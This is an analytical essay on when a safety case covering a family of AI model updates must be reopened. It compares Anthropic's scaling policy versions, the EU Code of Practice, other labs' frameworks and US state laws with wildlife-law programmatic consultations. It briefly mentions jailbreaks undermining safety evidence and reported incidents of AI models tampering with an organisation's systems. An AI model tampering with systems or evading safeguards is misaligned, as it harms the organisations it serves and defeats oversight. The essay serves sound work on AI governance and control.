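# When a safety case for a family of AI model updates must be reopened

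## The proposal, and the terms it depends on

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that using a system for a particular purpose is safe enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and the aerospace and car industries have since taken it up. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

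The transfer is difficult in practice because AI developers keep changing their models. They train a model further and save new checkpoints, which are saved states of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools and adjust its safeguards. Making a full safety case for each change would take a great deal of work. A single "family approval" could instead cover a described set of future checkpoints and updates. Such an approval cannot last forever, and the difficult part is deciding which events or measurements should end a developer's reliance on it and require a new assessment.

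### Claim, argument and evidence

The usual definition of a safety case comes from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which the British government's AI Security Institute quotes in *Safety cases at AISI*. Under this definition, a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Approval therefore applies to a particular use and setting as well as to the system, so a safety case for a model in a chat window doesn't cover the same model in a bank.

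*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with a thousand or more deaths is at least one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

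An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a developer wants to release a chat assistant that knows a lot of biology.

- Claim: people who use the assistant will not get significant help towards making a biological weapon.
- Argument: everything the model produces passes through a filter before a user sees it, so a filter that reliably catches dangerous material keeps that help away from users.
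- Evidence: skilled testers spent 500 hours trying to get dangerous answers past the filter, and experts judged that nothing they obtained would help a weapon-maker.

Now the developer adds a feature that lets the assistant write files for the user to download, but the filter reads only the text in the chat window. The parameters are unchanged, and the evidence is still an accurate record of what the testers did. The claim may still be true, since perhaps nobody will think to ask for a dangerous answer in a file. But the first half of the argument has failed, because some of the model's output no longer passes through the filter. Without that half, the 500 hours of testing do not support the claim.

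The developer has lost a reason to believe the system is safe, which is less serious than learning that it is dangerous. The repair may also be small. The developer could extend the filter to files and have the testers attack that route, and the rest of the case can stay as it is.

Other updates would have damaged different steps in the safety case. Switching to a faster, cheaper filter would not have affected the argument, but it would have made the evidence obsolete, because the testers attacked the old filter. Offering the assistant to anonymous users might have changed the claim itself, if the original case assumed that the developer knew who its customers were.

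A list of harmless updates that suits one safety case could also be wrong for another because the two rest on different kinds of argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments for AI safety into four categories: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the model is trustworthy despite having the ability, or credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. The filter example rests on control, so changes in how output reaches users can undermine it. Anything that makes the model more capable can undermine an inability argument. Further training can undermine an argument from trustworthiness, because it can alter how a model tends to behave.

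### What counts as an update

An update, then, is any change to a deployed model or to the system around it. Further training is the obvious kind. Several others leave the parameters alone:

- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation;
- the tools the model can operate, such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account;
- the computing time it may spend on each answer, since a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems;
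- the safeguards, including filters, monitoring and limits on who has access.

For agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds the rules for what the system remembers and the collection of documents it can consult. The survey recommends keeping numbered versions of all these items, as programmers do with code, and testing for loss of safety before changing any of them.

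Not everything on that list is minor, even though the "model" has not changed. A model that can only write text might draft a fraudulent payment order, but a person would still have to send it. With access to a payments system, the same model can send the order itself. Its knowledge and inclinations are the same, but a mistake or a malicious instruction now leads directly to a loss. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, conclude that in general nobody can assess a model's safety separately from the prompts, tools and working routines that surround it.

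Lee and colleagues also point out that the owner of a system may not control its updates. When a firm builds a product on another company's model, the supplier can change the model without notice. The firm's safety case then no longer describes the system in use, and the firm may not know it.

A safety case can also weaken when no one has updated anything, so watching only the updates is not enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists several ways this can happen, including the discovery of a clever jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) and a change outside AI that makes another part of an attack easier. In the filter example, publishing one good jailbreak would immediately invalidate the evidence.

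### Too slow or too stale

It would make little sense to write a complete new safety case whenever someone rewords the system prompt, even though a new case for every checkpoint and update looks like the safest policy. The contents list of the *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives some idea of the work involved. The part on just one threat, that models with bad goals could do serious damage in high-stakes settings, has eight main claims, two of them with four numbered subclaims each, and takes up nearly sixty pages before the appendix.

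Rushing evaluations can also make them worse. Anthropic keeps a page of changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In an entry from October 2024, the company reports that it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It says the extra days produced better tests because staff had longer to find out how to get the model's best performance. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The company is explaining why it relaxed its own rule, so its account should be read with some caution, but the mechanism is believable because a tester in a hurry is more likely to miss an ability that the model has. Strict checks also delay useful updates, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* points out, and some of those updates will be safety fixes.

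The opposite policy is to approve once and rely on that approval for later updates. Engineers can come close to this with aircraft software, which they freeze after certification. Lee and colleagues contrast that with AI systems, where retraining, new data and new tools keep invalidating evidence about earlier versions. An old approval then becomes what safety engineers call shelf-ware, a document that sits unread while the system it describes changes.

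Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases are especially prone to this. They say most of these cases justify only the decision to deploy, by reporting that the developer looked for problems and found none. In older industries, a safety case covers a system from the start of design until it is retired. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

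The criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a living document and ask developers to name in advance the conditions that call for an update. It also implies, though Feakins and colleagues do not say so, that a case built partly on evidence about the training process should cover more of a family than a case built on test scores alone. Test results are evidence about the finished model that was tested, so a new checkpoint puts them in doubt. Evidence about how a developer trains its models may carry over to the next one, provided the developer trains it in the same way. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims that the specific training processes behind the models it covers are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, pervasive bad goals. A new training method would remove the support for that claim, but a new system prompt would not affect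 it.

Lee and colleagues propose a middle course, a template for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed a set procedure for making the change, that the new version scores no worse than the old one on safety tests by a statistically significant margin, and that ongoing safety measurements stay within bounds it declared beforehand. This takes much less work than a full case, but each update still needs a new argument, which someone has to read.

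### One analysis for many models

A family approval goes further and covers a whole set of updates in advance. It starts from a reference model, which the developer has assessed in full and compares with every later model. The approval describes which updates it covers. It also lists reopening conditions, which are events or measurements that suspend reliance on the approval until someone has reassessed the safety case.

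Anthropic describes a version of the idea in footnote 2 of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company writes that a developer might provide "a single analysis covering a broad category of models" instead of a new one for each release. Anthropic's web page for the policy still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

The footnote is attached to a passage where Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must supply risk analyses and whether the arguments are good enough. It is only a suggestion, worded with "might", for how a future system of oversight could work across the industry. Anthropic does not specify there how broad a category may be, how long the analysis would remain valid, or what would end its validity.

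Anthropic's existing practice is close to this but not the same. In its risk reports, the company expects to analyse similar models together where it can justify the grouping, and the August report mainly discusses two, Mythos 5 and another labelled "Model 2". Those models already existed when the company wrote about them. An analysis that lets later releases go without their own must also cover models that nobody has trained yet, which is a much bolder claim to support with evidence.

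Buhl and colleagues had already sketched how a developer might do that. They want the scope of the case to list which later changes it covers and which need an updated case. Their illustration includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work in steps and use tools). It adds a second buffer for further training, equal to over a tenth of the computation used in the original training run. Once the model exceeds these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case. They offer the figures only to show the form such a rule could take, and do not claim that a case of this kind would be sufficient.

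A reopening condition fixes when someone has to look at the safety case again, but leaves open what counts as safe. Feakins and colleagues might object to any fixed trigger, since they criticise attempts to turn safety cases into rigid standards. But such a condition is arguably more necessary when the safety argument is flexible than when it is rigid.

The question is pressing now for two reasons. First, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), puts risk assessment requirements first among five principles for American legislation, and any legislature that adopts them will have to decide whether each release needs its own assessment. Second, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the AI Security Institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, concede that no one yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case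 for a frontier system. A family approval applies an argument that is already uncertain for one model to several.

### Two older fields with the same problem

American wildlife law has a developed procedure for approving activities before all their details are known. Under Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973, a federal agency must ensure that anything it carries out, pays for or permits is not likely to jeopardise a protected species or damage the habitat that the government has designated as critical for it. *Interagency Cooperation* (1986), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines jeopardising a species as appreciably reducing its chances of both surviving and recovering in the wild.

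Suppose a federal agency wants to rebuild a bridge over a river that holds a protected salmon. It is called the action agency because it proposes or permits the activity. It opens a formal consultation by writing to the consulting agency, which is the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service, depending on the species. The consultation closes when the consulting agency issues a biological opinion, its written finding on whether the work is likely to jeopardise the salmon or damage its critical habitat. An action agency with two hundred bridges to rebuild can ask for a programmatic consultation, which covers many actions in one review. The legal term for reopening a finished consultation when a listed condition occurs is reinitiation.

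Adaptive management came out of ecology. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling set out the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed it in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Nobody can predict exactly how a fish stock will respond to a given catch, and waiting for certainty would mean never fishing. So managers set a catch, monitor the stock, and adjust the next catch accordingly.

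Section 7 is attractive because its rules name the events that reopen an approval, and agencies have had to work with those rules since 1986. Adaptive management has a long record showing whether people who promised to monitor and adjust did so. AI models have little in common with species like salmon, so the procedures and the ways they fail are useful here, but the specific numbers are not.

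## What companies and laws now require when a model changes

No major developer yet works under a family approval as broad as the one in Anthropic's footnote, but developers already follow some voluntary and some legal rules on when a changed model needs a new assessment. Most of these rules leave it to the developer to judge how much change is too much. A few of the older ones used numerical thresholds instead.

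### Anthropic's current policy

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and practices on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It includes every public model and any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either through misalignment in high-stakes settings or by automating research. It always includes models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

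Anthropic publishes a system card, a technical document about the model, with each new model's release, but it publishes Risk Reports on a calendar schedule. A model released just after one report could therefore be in use for about six months before the next report covers it.

Anthropic shortens the wait in two cases. When it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days if the risks significantly exceed those of all the models already analysed.

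Those 30 days start when the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, which may be well after staff start using it. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes that determination on 1 May, the analysis is due by 31 May, three months after use began.

Anthropic gives no number for "significantly" in either case. Both tests also concern models, so they fit some updates badly. For example, it is unclear whether connecting an existing public model to a payments system would count as deploying a more capable model. The rule for changes to safeguards is looser. Anthropic commits either to keep to the safeguards it has described or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report, and to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

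Neither case covers incidents, although an incident can change the company's view of a risk. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the August report raised the risk rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Under version 3.4, such a change can wait for the next scheduled report.

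The policy calls for "appropriate justification" when Anthropic groups similar models in one analysis, but it doesn't define how similar they must be. The contents list of the August *Risk Report* suggests that grouping can save a lot of space. In the part on misalignment, the section on models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2 starts on page 75, and the next section starts on page 76.

### A threshold that depends on judgement

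Version 3.4's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard these judgements can be. A developer crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. The second condition requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate. The company has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026 and concedes in the changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

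METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, had extensive access to non-public data when it examined the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

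Five days later Anthropic announced, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

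That reading seems right. A developer can cross a threshold of this kind without updating any particular model, so checking a family approval only when a new checkpoint appears might miss the crossing. The consequences are also awkward to apply, because Version 3.4 requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold, but the November determination did not name such a model.

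Stopping releases is also mostly a matter of judgement. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delays in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors: when Anthropic has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, and when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

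### The numbers Anthropic used before

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a more definite rule. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. Either of two conditions was enough:

- the model performed better on automated tests in risky subjects, by an amount equal to at least a fourfold increase in Effective Compute;
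- six months' worth of finetuning and other improvements in drawing out its abilities had accumulated.

Effective Compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. A *K*-fold increase means that the new model performs as well as the old one would have with *K* times as much training computation. If a developer doubles its computation and better methods make each unit twice as productive, Effective Compute increases by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, which meets the first condition. The company officer responsible for the policy could also order comprehensive testing at any time.

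If a model met neither condition, version 2.2 required no further testing. This already amounted to approving a small family of models, because the company could rely on its assessment of one comprehensively tested model, the reference model, for later models until training had increased by a set multiple, usually fourfold, or the time limit passed. Anthropic had to forecast informally how further training and better prompting might raise test results before the next round of testing. If a model was only just below a danger threshold, the responsible officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

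Crossing the line also used to have heavier consequences. Anthropic had to show, ideally within about a month, that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stricter safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis when a model crosses the "significantly more capable" line.

Another advantage of a measured limit is that checks become more frequent when progress speeds up. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates a baseline rate of progress with a ninefold rise in effective scale each year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes log 4 ÷ log 9 of a year, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month deadline would have come first. At double the rate, an 81-fold yearly rise, a fourfold rise takes less than four months. Reports issued every six months would then each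 cover a ninefold increase, unless someone at the company judged that an earlier analysis was due.

Anthropic acknowledged some of the old rule's weaknesses in version 2.2. It called Effective Compute a fairly new concept that it might replace. Because it had no good way to measure finetuning's effect, it counted calendar months instead, so a busy month counted the same as an idle one.

Anthropic (2026) gave broader reasons when it announced version 3.0. Its danger thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

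Anthropic also argued that one developer could not achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. They were unhappy that the company dropped its commitment to pause, but on balance they preferred an honest policy to promises it would not keep.

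These are decent reasons for changing the danger thresholds, but weaker ones for dropping the fourfold rule, which only decided when to check a model. A developer can be unsure whether a model is dangerous and still know that it is well beyond the last model anyone tested thoroughly. The incentive problem is arguably another reason to use numbers, because a company that dislikes the answer can stretch "significantly" more easily than "four times". Lighter consequences reduce the temptation to stretch the wording, but Williams and Freund note that the new reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

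In a February 2026 entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic reported that showing a model had not reached one of its thresholds for automated research had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. So it had promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a new model with a named older one still requires judgement, but it is easier than deciding whether the new model has reached an abstract level of danger.

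### The European Code of Practice

European rules come closer to setting conditions for reopening a safety case. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing has mattered more since 2 August 2026, the date that the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives for the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

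The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two levels of review in Measure 1.2. At the lighter level, developers run tests, which may be automatic, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points in advance and must describe and justify them in their safety framework. The Code suggests basing these points on time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computing time per answer and the model's "affordances", which include the tools it can use. As a hypothetical example, a developer might test after every doubling of training computation and before connecting any new tool.

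If the lighter tests, monitoring or a serious incident give cause for concern, the developer widens its assessment or does a full one. A full assessment has four steps: identify the serious risks, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards and reassess if they are not. The developer may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. It must complete a full assessment before first placing the model on the market, and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 apply.

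Those conditions depend on the Model Report, in which the developer explains to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2(2) also requires the developer to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. In the biology example from the previous section, the developer might write that the justification fails if any of the model's output can reach users without passing through the filter. Anyone who later proposed file downloads could check the proposal against that written condition.

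Measure 7.6 then requires an update to the report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. It gives five examples:

1. one of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has occurred;
2. the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer;
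3. people's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so;
4. a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
5. new developments cast doubt on the original tests, greatly improve the available testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

This list is broader than Anthropic's two cases. It names new tools, and an incident or a better test developed by someone else can also be enough. Yet much depends on the word "materially", which the Code does not define with a number. The numbers are set at the lower level, where the developer chooses its own trigger points.

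The deadline depends on why the report must be updated. If the developer is deliberately changing a model on the market, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available, so the file-download feature would have to wait for both. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time after learning of the problem. If a stranger published a jailbreak, for example, the model could stay on the market while the developer worked on the report, unless some other duty required the developer to act.

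Measure 7.6 also requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market. Exceptions include a model that has not changed and one that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already assessed.

Anthropic's scaling policy therefore covers only some of the company's duties. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate documents, and a change too small to trigger the scaling policy's requirements could still require a full assessment in Europe.

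### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared companies' safety frameworks in November 2025. It listed version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Because companies revise these documents often, the dates matter.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses its risks. One report can therefore cover several releases. OpenAI's examples of deployments that need new coverage include a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers finetune it, if the change means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. They also include a minor update that turns out to be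 unexpectedly capable. The second example is sensible, but a developer can discover the unexpected capability only by testing updates that it expected to be minor.

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It repeats the assessment for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Its reasoning, similar to the European Code's, is that such a change may undermine the earlier justification for accepting the risk.

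In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI planned evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first version, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of finetuning progress. Anthropic had a fourfold rule, and all three companies later dropped their multiples. The differences between the multiples suggest that none of them rested on firm evidence about how much change is dangerous. A measured limit can still be useful, because a company can use even a rough number to decide when to look again.

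### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and describe any part that outside evaluators played.

The legislature left "substantially modified" undefined and required large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. Outsiders can hold a developer to its published criteria, though the developer could choose lenient ones. Anthropic used the same words in its proposal for federal legislation, under which developers would update system cards if they substantially modified their models.

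SB 53 is a disclosure law, so the state does not have to approve the report before the developer releases the model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they have communicated to the state.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York follows California in requiring published frameworks and disclosure, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer has been calling large modifications small, but because audits are annual, several more updates might reach the public first.

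### The rules compared

Anthropic has since replaced its rule, but the table includes it as the clearest example of a measured rule. "Before release" means before the release of the updated model.

| Rule | What triggers review | Measured or judged | Must review come before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Fourfold rise in Effective Compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Measured, with discretion to test sooner | Yes for a new model that met the trigger; a model already in use could stay in use during testing |
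| Anthropic, version 3.4: Risk Report | Three to six months since the last report | Calendar | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: public model | "Significantly more capable" than all models already analysed | Judged | Analysis due when the model is deployed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: internal model | Risks significantly exceed those of all models already analysed | Judged | No; due within 30 days of the determination |
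| EU Code, Measure 1.2: lighter tests | Trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies | Usually measured | Depends on the trigger points |
| EU Code, Measure 7.6: full assessment | Grounds to believe that the justification is materially undermined | Judged | Yes for a deliberate change; otherwise within a reasonable time |
| EU Code, Measure 7.6: regular update | Six months, for the most capable models | Calendar, with exceptions | No |
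| OpenAI, version 2 | Plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards reports do not address | Judged | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | First external deployment; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Judged | Yes for the first external deployment |
| California, SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Judged, by criteria that large developers publish | Disclosure before or at release; no state approval |

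## Choosing which future updates one approval can cover

Company policies and laws mostly specify when a developer should reassess a model that has changed. A family approval also needs a description, written before the updates exist, of which updates can go ahead without a full new safety case. American wildlife agencies have years of practice at this, and in 2026 two federal courts ruled on how much of the analysis those agencies may put off.

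### Framework and mixed programmes

In wildlife law, "take" means killing, injuring or harassing a protected animal. Take is normally illegal, even when it is an accidental result of lawful work. If a consulting agency expects some accidental take but does not think it would jeopardise the species, it attaches a statement to its biological opinion permitting a certain amount, called the take limit. People who follow the statement's terms are protected from liability. If the take exceeds the limit, the action agency must reopen the consultation immediately.

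Section 402.02 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets one programmatic consultation cover a set of similar, frequent or routine actions, such as two hundred bridge repairs, in particular areas. It can also cover a plan or policy that provides a framework for actions nobody has yet proposed in detail.

A framework programme does not by itself authorise any harmful work. Each later action needs its own Section 7 consultation, known as a step-down review, and no take can occur before that review. The review will set the take limit for each bridge, so Section 402.14(i)(7) does not require a take limit for the programme.

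A mixed programme also approves some actions outright. Suppose the bridge programme sets design standards for rebuilding and also lets crews clear driftwood from the piers whenever they need to. Each rebuilding project still needs its step-down review. Driftwood clearing gets no further review, so if it is reasonably certain to harm salmon, the consulting agency has to set a take limit for it at the start.

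Section 402.14(c)(4) allows one request to cover several similar actions in an area, a whole programme or part of a larger plan, but only if the consulting agency agrees. The action agency must still consider the effects of the actions as a whole. For example, mud from twenty bridge repairs in one summer could bury the salmon's eggs, even if mud from a single repair would do no lasting harm. The request must also describe the purpose, timing, place and components of the work in enough detail for the consulting agency to assess the effects.

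Section 402.14(k) deals with projects that a statute allows an agency to carry out in steps. Offshore oil is an example, because the government sells leases long before anyone knows where the wells will go. The consulting agency gives its opinion on the next step, along with its views on the entire project. The action agency may then take that step on five conditions:

- the opinion does not conclude that the step would jeopardise a species or damage its critical habitat;
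- the agency continues to consult on the whole project and obtains an opinion for each step that needs one;
- it keeps gathering the data for a final opinion on the whole;
- it makes no irreversible commitment that would rule out safer alternatives;
- there is a reasonable likelihood that the whole project will comply with the law.

The last condition stops an agency from starting a course of action without good reason to think it can finish lawfully. An AI developer seeking approval for the first few checkpoints of a much larger training programme could face the same requirement.

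*Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service, 2025) proposes revising parts of the Section 7 rules, but the definitions of framework and mixed programmes were still in effect in June 2026.

### Florida's wetland permits

Builders and miners need a permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act to put dredged or fill material into protected waters. The Army Corps of Engineers normally issues these permits, but a state can take over for some waters if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves. Florida applied to do so in August 2020. It has hundreds of protected species and expected about a tenth of its permits to need legal cover for accidental "take", which includes harming or killing protected animals. Permit-holders under a state programme would ordinarily have to get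 that cover from the wildlife agencies one at a time, which Florida said was burdensome and could take years.

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Zeldin* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how Florida tried to avoid this. Under Florida's plan, the EPA would hold one programmatic consultation on its decision to approve the state's programme, and the resulting take statement would protect every future permit-holder.

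The Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) issued its biological opinion that November. It concluded that the programme was not likely to jeopardise any species, although it had not analysed the effects on particular species at particular sites. The FWS considered such an analysis neither feasible nor required, because nobody knew where future applications would come from. Each application would be examined later through a "technical assistance" process.

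Under that process, Florida would decide whether a project was likely to harm protected species. The FWS would receive every application and could comment. If the FWS found that a project might harm a species, Florida had to add protections or refuse the permit. If the FWS did not comment, that did not count as agreement. During the planning, an FWS employee had warned Florida and the EPA to "be careful of using words like consultation" when they meant coordination and technical assistance.

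The FWS set no take limit either. Florida would estimate the take for each permit, and the FWS would keep track. If a project exceeded its estimate, Florida would reopen that permit and work out further protections with the FWS. Nobody would have to reopen the federal consultation on the programme, even if a new species gained legal protection.

The EPA approved the programme in December 2020, and environmental groups sued within weeks. A trial court threw out the approval in February 2024. The programme's scale helps explain why Florida wanted a streamlined process. *The Battle Over Wetlands Permitting Authority Continues in Florida* (Phillips and Sliger, 2026) cites state figures of more than 8,700 applications processed and more than 600 individual permits issued over about three years.

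### Where the judges agreed and where they split

All three appeal judges found the take statement unlawful. It set no limit on take, named no specific measures for reducing harm, and released the federal agencies from their duty to reopen the consultation. The D.C. Circuit doubted that a limit had been impossible to set, and repeated the trial judge's remark that, with about 150 panthers left in Florida, a yearly statewide limit is not difficult to imagine. If the FWS couldn't produce an estimate, it could have left the matter to later Section 7 consultations.

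The judges also agreed that the EPA should have consulted the National Marine Fisheries Service. The EPA had considered only the waters where Florida would issue permits, but material discharged there could affect sturgeon downstream.

The judges split over the biological opinion. Judge Pan thought it unlawful because it handed the analysis to a weaker process. In her view, programmatic consultations "may delay but may not avoid" Section 7's requirements. Judge Wilkins agreed that the opinion should be set aside, but only because its favourable conclusion depended on the defective take statement. He added that the agencies had never explained why they could not use incremental steps or an expedited consultation (a formal consultation on an agreed, shorter timetable). Judge Henderson dissented and would have left both the opinion and the EPA's approval of the programme in place.

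Only one of the three judges held that leaving the analysis to a weaker process was unlawful in itself. Phillips and Sliger overstate this finding by attributing it to the court. All three judges supported a narrower point, that an approval protecting future actions needs either a measurable limit or a later full-strength review that will set one.

Judge Pan compared Florida's plan to a trucking company owner offering to do his own safety inspections if the authorities register his whole fleet at once. Judge Wilkins thought this unfair to Florida, since the state would issue permits rather than apply for them. That objection would not apply to an AI developer, which would build the later models, test them and profit from their release. The comparison therefore fits a family approval better than it fits Florida's plan.

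The case may not be over. In June, Florida asked the Supreme Court for more time to petition it, arguing that the case raises important questions under both the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act (State of Florida, 2026). The Chief Justice extended the deadline to 24 August (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Florida v. Center for Biological Diversity*, 2026). On 7 August, Florida and the federal agencies asked the appeals court to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. That request was still pending when Phillips and Sliger wrote, and a petition to the Supreme Court was a possible next step if it failed.

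### The coal-mining decision

Two months after the Florida ruling, a trial judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied it to coal mining in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement* (2026). The case concerned a 2020 biological opinion on the federal office that regulates surface coal mines. The office issues mining permits itself in some states, but in "primacy" states, such as Kentucky and West Virginia, the state issues them and the office supervises. The environmental groups that sued were worried about animals like the Guyandotte River crayfish, which they say survives in only two streams.

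The biological opinion treated the two groups of states differently. Where the federal office issued the permits, each mine that might affect a protected species would go through a step-down review, which would also estimate the take. In primacy states, a coordination process replaced that review. The state chose how much information to send to the FWS and made the first judgement about harm. If the two disagreed, the dispute could go up to the Secretary of the Interior. The state could still reject the Secretary's proposal and issue the permit, but the mine would then lose its protection from liability for take.

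Judge Sooknanan struck down the part of the biological opinion on primacy states. It had no take limit and no proper analysis of effects, and it relied on a process weaker than Section 7 consultation. Unlike Florida's process, this one committed the FWS to participate, but the FWS could not block a permit. The opinion listed take above the permitted amount as a reason to reopen the consultation, but it set no amount for those states.

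The government pointed out that primacy states had followed a technical assistance process for nearly five decades, but the record did not show that the process protected wildlife. The judge observed that, according to the biological opinion, the mining rules alone would not necessarily prevent harm, which was why the FWS had relied on the new coordination process.

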